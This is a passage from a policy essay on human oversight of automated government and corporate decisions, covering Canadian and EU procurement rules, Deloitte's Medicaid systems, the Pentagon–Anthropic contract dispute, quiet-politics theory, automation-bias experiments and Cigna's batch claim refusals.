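Agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The 2024 inventories, compiled under the earlier rules, listed more than 1,700 uses, and agencies identified 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. Agencies had received extra time to meet the requirements for most of the 227, so the inventories were better evidence that the systems existed than that the safeguards were in place. The inventories also rely on each agency to classify its own uses. If an agency decides that a score is only advisory, it does not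 have to show that anyone has tested the tool or ever disagrees with it.

The federal rules have two large gaps. They do not bind the states, which run Medicaid and unemployment insurance and bought the software behind the Arkansas, Idaho and Michigan cases. They also exclude national security systems.

### Canada's levels and Europe's model clauses

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, is more specific about when a person must decide. A federal department first answers a long questionnaire about the system, the decision and the people it affects. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. Level I covers decisions with slight, brief and reversible effects, and Level IV covers those with very serious and irreversible effects.

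At Levels I and II, software may decide without a person's direct involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must be able to intervene at specific points, and a person must make the final decision. The head of the department must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, must approve a Level IV system. Under the American memos, an official inside the agency can waive a safeguard without asking a minister.

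The directive also requires a department that licenses proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it, including for an audit or a court case. Such a term would have allowed Idaho to examine its replacement assessment, though recipients would still have needed the right to see what the state found.

Grading each kind of decision separately makes the rules practical, but it leaves out the combined effect of automating many of them. Suppose a department runs 30 programmes and places 25 of them at Level II because any single mistake would be moderate and easy to reverse. It can lawfully automate all 25. Even if each assessment is correct, the department could lose most of the employees who know how to judge a case.

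A group of public buyers and experts working with the European Commission has published model contract clauses for AI, based on terms that the city of Amsterdam developed for its own suppliers. The 2025 edition has a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for other systems. A public body can attach the clauses to its ordinary contract, which still has to cover price, liability and ownership of the software.

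The full version turns many of the Act's requirements into promises the vendor makes to the buyer. The vendor must document the system, keep logs, design it so people can oversee it, and allow audits. The vendor must also help the buyer explain individual results, including the main factors behind them and what would have changed the outcome. A caseworker could then tell a claimant that the tool flagged her because two of her addresses did not match, and that proof of her move would clear the flag.

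Public bodies can choose whether to use the European contract clauses, whereas Canada's directive is mandatory for the federal departments it covers. But if a vendor refuses to explain a result, a contract lets the public body withhold payment or sue without waiting for a regulator, and an internal directive doesn't provide those remedies. A person affected by the decision generally can't enforce the contract, because they aren't a party to it.

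### One vendor and at least 20 states

When many governments buy similar software from the same company, the same fault can appear in many places. In January 2024 the American advocacy groups NHeLP, EPIC and Upturn asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate Deloitte, the consultancy that built TennCare Connect. Their *Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* (2024) lists 20 states that use Deloitte's software to decide who qualifies for Medicaid. It focuses on Texas, where the groups allege that errors in the system have harmed hundreds of thousands of people.

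The Texas system first tries to renew a person's health coverage using records the state already has. If that fails, it sends the person a form. If the form does not come back within 30 days, the system ends the coverage without any action by a caseworker. Details of how the automated renewal works are not public.

Such a timer is fair only if the rest of the system works. In New Mexico, people reported that Deloitte's system "swallowed" documents they had submitted, and the state then refused them benefits because it had not received the documents. In Delaware in 2023, the system gave people about two weeks to return a form, though federal law required at least 30 days.

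Some faults resembled earlier ones elsewhere. Rhode Island's system, launched in 2016 despite warnings that it was not ready, could not sort applicants into the correct Medicaid categories. Three years later TennCare Connect, the subject of the 2024 judgment against Tennessee, failed to link some newborns to their mothers, which left gaps in the newborns' coverage. It also loaded federal records incorrectly, and so wrongly found some disabled or poor people ineligible.

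The complaint is one side's accusation and does not prove that the same code failed in every state. Each state has its own Medicaid rules, and officials who launched systems too early bear some of the blame. But the groups make a good case that lessons from one state did not reliably reach the next. After the trouble in Rhode Island, Deloitte itself acknowledged that “it would have been a very good idea for us to go to pilot.”

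A clause in each state's contract could have reduced this problem. It would have required the vendor to tell the state within ten working days about any error in another customer's system that had caused eligible people to lose coverage, and to test whether the state's system had the same fault. When Tennessee discovered the gap in its programming for newborns, the other states would have received a description of it. Each could then have run a few invented births through its software to check whether the babies got coverage. The vendor would have to make sure its contract with Tennessee allowed it to share the information.

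A state acting alone might hesitate to ask for an error-sharing clause, because the vendor could raise its price. The federal government has more influence. According to NHeLP, EPIC and Upturn, it pays 90% of the cost of designing and building an approved Medicaid eligibility system and 75% of the cost of running it. Federal officials already make this money conditional on accurate and timely decisions, so they could also require an error-sharing clause. The clause would then apply in every state that accepted the money, without separate negotiations.

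The clause would work only if vendors reported errors honestly and states had staff who could run the tests. It would do little for someone whose form arrived late for a good reason. To protect that person, the contract would have to require a caseworker to review the file before the system ends anyone's coverage, and the state would have to pay the caseworker.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also use a contract to remove limits on what it hands over to software. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, sought this in its dispute with the AI company Anthropic. It had been using the company's model Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025, it asked Anthropic to accept “all lawful uses” instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

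In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Like the rules on high-impact AI, this was a purchasing rule that a single official adopted in a memorandum, but it worked in the opposite direction. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused, and on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that the department would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it.

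Pentagon officials argued that elected leaders acting within the law should make military decisions, and that a supplier must not be able to veto those decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had expected the department to call it in real time for permission to make exceptions. He also pointed out that the company could change the model's behaviour in later versions. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank that supports the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says that restrictions on lawful uses create uncertainty about a tool the military depends on.

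Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. It said its restrictions were purely contractual and that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the department was running it. It had also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Because the department had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who is also hearing the Workday case, ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. She found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. The first law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an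 "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit the definition.

Lin found the official explanation unconvincing, partly because Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation to say the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Hegseth had also threatened to use a different law to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which made little sense if Claude was dangerous. But Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another vendor. Her ruling therefore protects a company from punishment for refusing a contract term, though the government can still insist on the term.

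The department won the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold its use of the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its functions. The majority held that the law applies even to a company that acts openly and with good motives, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential term, not for its opinions. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

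The two courts also weighed future versions of Claude differently. The appeals court reasoned that Anthropic would shape each new version through training, and that the department could not keep using an old one forever. Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers test every new model before approving it, and that the government had not explained why those tests would miss sabotage. Her point is strong against the claim of hidden sabotage but weaker against the majority's broader concern, because a test that reveals a new restriction does not give the department a model without it.

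Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government had appealed in April against an earlier, temporary order by Lin (Axios, *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling*, 2026). Her August ruling was still in effect in late September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026), but it is unclear whether the government has appealed against it.

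For other vendors, the cost of refusing may matter more than the legal details. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. In Lin's court, the company gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the agreement's value. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A smaller company that wanted to keep a person in charge of some decision would have even more reason to give in.

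## Why critics say quiet venues favour business and bypass voters

The Pentagon could pressure Anthropic because it was a large customer with unusual legal powers. Critics of quiet venues think that in most obscure policy disputes, companies pressure officials instead. They doubt that regulators, standards committees or purchasing offices will do much to limit delegation to software while the public isn't watching. Some also object to the venues themselves, because voters cannot remove a federal judge or a member of a standards committee.

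### How business wins when few people are watching

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper developed the argument about business in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a book about company takeovers. Quiet politics is policymaking on issues that few voters follow. His main finding, stated in the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that business power falls as political salience rises.

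None of this requires bribery, because officials who write rules on technical subjects need information, and the companies concerned usually have most of it. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) argues that politicians have little incentive to learn about a subject that voters ignore, and that governments want to know what companies need in order to prosper. Giving business a central role therefore suits both politicians and business. Once an issue becomes prominent, politicians worry about the next election, and business has to compete with other groups for public support.

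Suppose a government wants to set a minimum time for caseworkers to review each score from a benefits tool. The vendor has records from all its customers showing that a review takes one minute on average, but no claimants' group has records of the mistakes caseworkers missed in that minute. An honest official might settle on one minute because nobody offered another figure.

Culpepper's evidence came from comparing the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can lead to layoffs and undo agreements between managers and workers, so voters had good reason to care about the rules. But the public rarely paid attention, political parties and legislatures largely stayed out of the issue, and organised managers made the rules.

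The takeover cases show that a high-stakes issue can stay obscure, as software that makes decisions about benefits has. They are weaker evidence of what public attention would have changed, because the public so seldom took an interest. Executive pay is a better test of the effect of attention. In March 2013, 67.9% of Swiss voters backed an initiative against "fat-cat salaries" although business opposed it.

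Business also wins some public fights. Publicity improves its opponents' chances but doesn't make them likely to win. Morgan and Ibsen describe how Swiss companies helped defeat a proposed inheritance tax by warning that investors would leave. German banks deliberately drew attention to EU rules on how much capital they had to hold, arguing that strict rules would reduce lending to small firms, and the EU loosened the requirements. An AI vendor could similarly warn that compulsory human review would bring back the benefits office's old backlog.

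In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper reconsidered his argument after a decade of rising populism. Populist parties had attacked the experts and elite networks on which quiet influence depends, and businesses had become more divided. He thought quiet politics was still thriving, however. He wrote that sending an issue to an expert committee still favours business, because firms appoint many of the experts and some experts are themselves managers.

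He also accepted evidence from Denmark that powerful trade unions benefit from quiet negotiations. This suggests that quiet venues favour whichever organisations already have a place in them, as Danish unions do. Benefit claimants and rejected job applicants seldom belong to any organisation that could negotiate for them.

### What Culpepper says about AI

Culpepper told Matt Grossmann in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026) that most voters on both the left and the right want more regulation of AI, while political leaders hold back. He calls such views latent opinion, which has little effect on politics until an event focuses it. In their book *Billionaire Backlash*, he and Taeku Lee argue that a corporate scandal can be such an event if a determined campaigner has a solution ready.

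Their account of data protection is the closest they come to a controlled comparison. In early 2013, lobbyists were weakening the draft GDPR with amendments. That June, Edward Snowden revealed how closely technology companies had worked with American and British intelligence agencies. European politicians responded to the public's anger by toughening the draft. The Obama administration finished its own privacy proposal much later, after consulting closely with the technology companies, and the proposal failed.

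If Culpepper is right, quiet enforcement such as the fine on Uber depends on a law that got much of its strength from a very public scandal. But he also attributes the different outcomes to timing and institutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of public attention.

In the Ash Center's *Sinking Yachts*, an interviewer suggested that Europe regulates technology more because it has good officials. Culpepper replied that good officials matter but are not enough on their own, and he doubted that the EU's AI Act was influencing what happens with AI in the world. He supports independent regulators for some questions that need calm judgment. But he worries that business groups always seem to have evidence for their own view, and that governments listen to them more often.

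Culpepper's remedy is hard to apply to gradual delegation. In an interview with Gultasli, *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*, he describes a scandal as corporate wrongdoing that becomes public and salient. In the opening example, the benefits office bought a lawful tool and stopped replacing people who retired, which would attract little public attention. He thinks events such as mass unemployment, a financial crash or an attack that shuts down hospitals could bring about AI regulation. Laws passed after such an event would probably contain little about caseworkers.

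Recent politics gives some support to both parts of this assessment. According to Kahn (2026), in *The times they are a-changin’*, the White House was working to block AI regulation in December 2025 but had softened its position by the following May as a public backlash grew. Marwick (2026) reports in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* that in November, candidates who had campaigned against Big Tech won across the United States, and ballot measures to curb data centres passed overwhelmingly. Data centres again drew attention, unlike decisions inside a benefits office.

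### Who lobbies where

American lobbying records offer a partial test of the claim about business. Organisations that lobby the federal government must report every quarter which issues they worked on, how many lobbyists they used and whom they contacted. The reports from 2008 to 2016 contain about 1.1 million entries, each covering one client's lobbying on one issue in one quarter. Lobbyists contacted Congress in 76% of the entries, the executive branch in 40%, and both in 16%.

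Money made it much easier to lobby both Congress and the executive branch. Organisations that assigned many lobbyists to an issue were over 30 percentage points more likely to approach both than those that assigned few. They could therefore oppose an unwelcome rule at the agency and also ask Congress to stop it.

Public attention slightly changed where organisations lobbied. When the share of Americans who called an issue the country's most important problem rose sharply, groups with the fewest lobbyists became about four percentage points less likely to lobby Congress alone and nearly four points more likely to lobby only the executive branch. Groups with the most lobbyists became 3.5 points more likely to concentrate on Congress and correspondingly less likely to lobby both branches.

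The same figures imply that on obscure issues, agencies hear relatively more from well-staffed organisations and less from small ones, as Culpepper's theory would predict. But the records leave out courts and standards committees, and they show where groups lobbied, not whether they succeeded. They also count a large charity as well resourced, just as they do a company.

Companies are well represented in public fights too. *Generative Influence*, a report by the American consumer group Public Citizen, counts more than 3,500 lobbyists on AI, data centres and self-driving vehicles, the vast majority working for corporate interests. The group blames the surge in lobbying for holding up federal regulation, even though polls have shown for years that the public wants it. If so, business has blocked action in Congress on an issue that voters had already noticed.

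### Who can afford a seat on a standards committee

Standards bodies match Culpepper's description more closely than courts do, because committees of experts, many from the companies concerned, make the decisions. JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, lets consumer groups such as ANEC take part, but taking part does not guarantee them influence.

A vendor that lends the committee an engineer for one day a week over three years supplies about 140 days of work. The engineer can try out each draft clause on the vendor's product and return with wording that suits it. To send someone as often, a claimants' charity with four employees would have to give up a fifth of one person's time, and it has no product to test the wording on. Even if companies and charities had equal numbers of committee members, the companies would probably write more of the text.

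A list of members and their employers is only a rough measure of influence, because some consultants depend on vendors for their income and some company engineers argue for stricter rules. Knowing whose comments changed the drafts would be more useful. Researchers could study this using only the comments on JTC 21's quality management draft if the committee published each one with its author and the response to it.

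### The democratic objection

A quiet venue could still be the wrong place to decide even if business did not dominate it. As with oversight standards, expertise cannot settle how many wrong refusals are acceptable or when claimants should get a human decision. A legislature can debate such questions in public and fund more caseworkers if it wants them, whereas a court considers only the parties before it and usually cannot raise the money.

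On the right, Texas Policy Research's *AI Governance Is Shifting From Legislatures to Courts and Bureaucrats* makes this case from a limited-government position. It starts with an American Bar Association report that favours ethical guidelines and best practices over detailed statutes. It argues that such guidelines are voluntary at first, but judges then use them to decide whether someone deployed AI responsibly, and regulators use them to assess compliance. Businesses follow them to avoid liability, and by the time legislators take up the subject, they often approve rules that already exist.

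Texas Policy Research's main example is the Texas AI law of 2025, which relies partly on outside risk frameworks. State budget officials expected the law to require 20 new employees and cost $24.9 million in its first two years, then more than $10.2 million a year. But the group also reports that legislators narrowed the bill considerably before passing it, so they did more than approve what others had decided. The group has also said that a temporary federal pause on state AI regulation may be preferable to many different state laws, though a pause would stop elected state legislators from making the choices the group wants legislators to make.

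Critics on the left worry more about corporate power than about the size of government. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, describe big AI companies' control over regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, criticise governments for regulating new technology with old laws written for other purposes and industries. They call the result "regulatory debt" and compare it to the quick fixes programmers make under deadline that make later work harder.

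Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations, and Congress never decided when the government should be able to impose one. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with its own powers over safety testing, competition and data protection. Officials would still make many decisions, but only after elected representatives had set the terms.

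Critics also reject proposals to let the AI industry regulate itself through a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a federal agency supervises it. A standards committee whose work the European Commission must approve has somewhat similar oversight, but an American company that follows a voluntary framework may have no such supervisor.

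### How defenders of quiet venues reply

Courts and agencies mostly apply laws that legislatures have passed. The European Parliament and national governments adopted the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions, and Congress passed the discrimination and credit reporting laws behind the American hiring cases. Legislators can also change a law if they dislike how judges read it. This answers the objection that these venues bypass voters well when the statute addresses the question, but it is less convincing when a court has to decide whether a law from 1970 treats an AI ranking of job applicants as a credit report, since no legislator in 1970 could have considered that question.

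Congress may also be too weak to correct the courts. Lenhart writes in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (2026) that Congress has just over half as many committee staff as it did at its peak in the early 1990s, and that lobbyists heavily influence or even write much of its legislation. State legislatures have similar problems. Culpepper told Grossmann that Amazon wrote Virginia's privacy law and gave it to a legislator, who introduced it. A fair comparison of standards committees with legislatures should therefore account for legislatures' own dependence on companies for expertise.

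Doing nothing also leaves value judgments to unelected people. If no court or regulator intervenes, the vendor and a manager will decide which score stops a person's benefits. This reply best supports rules that require notice, reasons and records, because they leave the larger choices open and help legislators find out what is happening. It gives less support to a judge or committee that wants to fix the number of caseworkers, since that would move the decision from one unelected group to another.

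American agencies have become more answerable to the elected president. *AI has no future without credible regulation* (Mukunda, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies at will. But a voter who dislikes a rule on loan software can hardly use a presidential election to say so. The president can also now remove a regulator who has offended a powerful company, which would make the first objection to quiet venues more serious.

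Finally, groups without much money have also won. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems spent years in court successfully challenging EU-US data privacy arrangements. Campaigners also won the SyRI case and secured the fine on Uber. These cases show that business does not control every quiet venue, but they do not show how often it loses.

Most of these victories came from courts and from a regulator that had received a formal complaint. A judge has to answer each side's arguments and give reasons, and can often order a company to disclose what it knows. A standards committee or purchasing office can simply adopt the best-prepared proposal. Culpepper's argument therefore gives more reason to distrust committees and purchasing offices than courts. Even in court, though, companies can afford more lawyers and can settle cases they expect to lose.

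### What evidence could separate the two sides

The most useful research would compare similar rules that received different amounts of attention. One possible pair is Britain's rules on facial recognition in policing and on AI in welfare benefits, since far more people there have heard of the first. Researchers could record what companies and campaign groups asked for during each consultation and how much of it the final rules contained. They could then check whether people affected by a mistake could get it corrected. If Culpepper is right, companies should have got more of what they wanted in the benefits rules than in the policing rules.

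But the two subjects differ in other ways. Judges may protect people from the police more carefully than they protect claimants, regardless of press coverage. A better comparison would follow a single rule that became famous while officials were still drafting it, as the GDPR did in 2013. If the same decision-makers accepted companies' amendments before the publicity and rejected them afterwards, public attention would be the most likely explanation.

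Research can settle less of the democratic objection. It could show how often legislatures revise what courts and agencies have decided about software, and whether ordinary citizens would choose the same rules after hearing both sides. Frequent revisions would weaken the claim that quiet decisions become difficult to change before legislators can reconsider them. But someone who believes that only elected representatives may make these choices would still object to a judge's rule, even if most citizens liked it.

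## Whether legal wins restore human judgment or only add a signature

Many legal wins over automated decisions have led to a requirement that a person take part. Michigan's unemployment agency promised human review of every fraud allegation, Medicare required a professional to review its private insurers' refusals of care, and the Dutch authority fined Uber after finding that no human took part in suspending drivers. Supporters of venue shifting expect such requirements to restore human judgment, while critics expect people to sign off on a machine's output without really examining it.

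### What courts can change by themselves

In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued that American courts can seldom produce significant social reform without political support, because judges cannot raise money or send officials to enforce their orders. His best-known evidence concerns segregated schools. The Supreme Court ruled against segregation in 1954, but ten years later only about 1% of Black children in the South attended school with white children. Congress then passed the Civil Rights Act, which let the government withhold money from segregated districts, and by the early 1970s the share was about 90%.

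Rosenberg allowed that a ruling can succeed if defying it is expensive, or if officials already want the reform and can use the ruling to ask for resources. A benefits manager who wanted more caseworkers could show the court order to the finance ministry, but one who bought the software to save on salaries would look for the cheapest way to comply.

Michael McCann took a more hopeful view in *Rights at Work* (1994), a study of the American campaign for equal pay for different jobs of comparable worth. Courts largely turned against these claims in the 1980s, but McCann found that the lawsuits still brought publicity, helped unions recruit and made employers more willing to bargain. In Washington State, a public employees' union won its case in 1983 and lost on appeal in 1985, but the state still settled for about $100 million in pay rises.

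If McCann is right, a ruling that requires human review could be useful even if managers treat it as a formality at first. A caseworkers' union could cite it when negotiating a limit on files per day. But this requires an organised group that outlasts the lawsuit, and claimants seldom have one. The Arkansas home-care case partly supports both McCann and Rosenberg. The court's ban lasted only until the state had followed the correct procedure, as Rosenberg would expect, but the lawyers' campaign among recipients helped remove the algorithm permanently.

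Rosenberg and McCann studied changes that outsiders could verify. Anyone can count the children in a classroom or read a pay scale, but it is hard to see whether a caseworker thought about a file before signing it. An institution can therefore pretend to comply with a demand for human judgment more easily than with an order to desegregate a school.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

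*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) developed this suspicion into a general critique. It examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

Green first objects that most research suggests people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often rejected algorithmic advice to release defendants, and so detained more people. Green also objects that a promise of human oversight makes a faulty tool look safe to adopt. If something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the junior employee who approved the result.

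He would instead require an agency to show, with evidence, that a tool suits the decision and that any human oversight of it works. The agency could use the tool only after the public had reviewed and approved its case. A regulator or purchasing office could demand the evidence quietly, but public approval requires public attention, and venue shifting is meant to work without it.

### How people review a machine's advice

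Automation bias is trusting a machine's output too much. A reviewer with this bias may follow a wrong recommendation, or may miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. However, the suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, which may be a higher error rate than a working product would have.

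Newer experiments have more mixed results. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians on 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

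When the physician was right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the supportive sources were not assigned at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. The gap is still a reason to worry that explanations won't make software easier to oversee. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the loss.

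Decisions about jobs and loans are closer to the work of a benefits office. At the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, so they were not rubber-stamping it, but they were as likely to follow biased advice as fair advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

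The effort required to correct an AI also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. The benefits office in the opening example created the same problem when it required caseworkers to justify in writing every score they overruled.

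The best evidence on the other side is *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in an American child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and for a random selection of families they could consult a risk score from 1 to 20. When teams had the score, children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, although the teams did not investigate more families. The workers did not follow the scores mechanically. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have alone, though the agency could not legally test that directly.

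The social workers had several advantages over the caseworkers in the benefits office. They discussed each report as a group, had information the algorithm lacked, and could ignore the score without explaining why. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of earlier experiments, similarly found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did their usual kind of work. Overall, nine studies detected the bias and four did not.

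In a crossover trial of pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations. That percentage is calculated over all observations, including those in which the AI was right, so it doesn't show how often pathologists resisted wrong advice.

### Cigna's batch refusals

The best-known alleged case of nominal review is at the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx, which checks whether the test or treatment on a claim is on a list Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for refusal, and company doctors sign off on these refusals in batches. Internal documents showed that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending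 an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals could correct few of the system's mistakes.

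Cigna disputes this account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients. The company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that PxDx speeds up approvals, and that its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before they approve a refusal.

An internal spreadsheet offers a check on the pace that doesn't rely on the disputed average. According to ProPublica, it attributed 121,000 refusals to one doctor in the first two months of 2022. If the spreadsheet is right and the doctor worked 40 seven-hour days on nothing else, the doctor spent about eight seconds on each claim. That may be enough time to compare two codes, but it isn't enough to read a medical record.

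Under the patients' health plans, a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx met this condition because its doctors could approve or refuse each claim. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, Judge Dale Drozd rejected the reading that the plans let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that, if the patients' allegations were true, Cigna had violated a California law under which only a licensed professional may refuse care as unnecessary. He reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the algorithm.

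Drozd had to assume the allegations were true, so he did not decide what Cigna's doctors did. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the two sides proposed to finish their written arguments about a class action in March 2027. But Drozd's reasoning already goes further than *Consumers' Research*, in which the Supreme Court let an agency approve figures by staying silent.

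### What real review would cost

The number of reviewers an institution needs is its daily cases times the minutes each case takes, divided by the minutes in a working day. Cigna's 300,000 refusals took 1.2 seconds each, or 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about two months for 90 doctors working seven-hour days.

Cigna might not hire those doctors even if a court required real review. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills without reading them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, it expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If proper review cost more than that, Cigna would save money by paying the claims. Patients would be better off, but doctors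 would exercise no more judgment than before.

The benefits office cannot pay every claim, so its staffing matters more. Suppose three caseworkers on seven-hour days must handle 300 flagged claims a day. If agreeing with a score takes one minute and overruling it takes twenty, they can overrule at most 50 scores a day. If 80 of the scores are wrong, at least 30 mistakes will remain, however conscientious the caseworkers are. The office would need 15 caseworkers to spend twenty minutes on every flagged claim.

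Good review may not always take twenty minutes. The social workers in the child protection trial had to decide within minutes. But five people who discuss a report for six minutes use half an hour of staff time.

### Which tests an outsider could apply

Green found that policies on "meaningful" oversight broadly agree that reviewers must be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overruling the software must not damage a reviewer's career when managers set targets for speed. The table compares five possible tests by the evidence a court or inspector could obtain.

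| Test | Evidence | How nominal review could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to overrule | Manuals, job descriptions and software permissions | Managers discourage staff from using their authority |
| Time | Staffing, case counts and times of opening and signing files | Staff leave files open without reading them |
| Information | Records of what reviewers could see and what they opened | Staff open documents but ignore them |
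| Recorded reasons | Notes written when the reviewer decided | A template or language model writes the notes |
| Override rate | Logs of recommendations and final decisions | Staff overrule the wrong cases to meet a quota |

Authority, which mattered in the humanities grants ruling, is the easiest of these tests for a court to check. It is also the weakest, because the caseworkers in the benefits office always had authority. Reliance in practice, the question in the SCHUFA case, is a stricter test.

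The time a reviewer spends is better evidence of inadequate review than of good review, because eight seconds is too short for a careful reading but ten minutes does not guarantee one. Recorded reasons are most useful if the reviewer wrote them before anyone complained. According to Sales, English courts strongly resist justifications a public body produces afterwards, and the body has a duty to explain the relevant facts fully to the court. However, judges seldom hear witnesses in these cases, so a well-written note would be hard to challenge.

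The override rate can mislead in both directions. If a tool is right 98% of the time, perfect reviewers will overrule it in only 2% of cases. The professionals in the Commission's experiment rejected 45% of the advice, which would look like independent judgment in a log, but they were no better at resisting the biased advice. An inspector therefore needs to know how often reviewers overrule wrong recommendations and how often they overrule right ones. Measuring both rates requires files with known answers, such as the planted errors a vendor might use to test oversight under the European standard. A court could hardly run such a test itself, but it could order an institution to have one done.

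Landau and colleagues also recommend that agencies monitor how many people challenge decisions and why, because a high rate may reveal a flaw in the system. A low rate would be weak evidence of good review, since Cigna expected 95% of patients not to appeal.

### What data would settle the question

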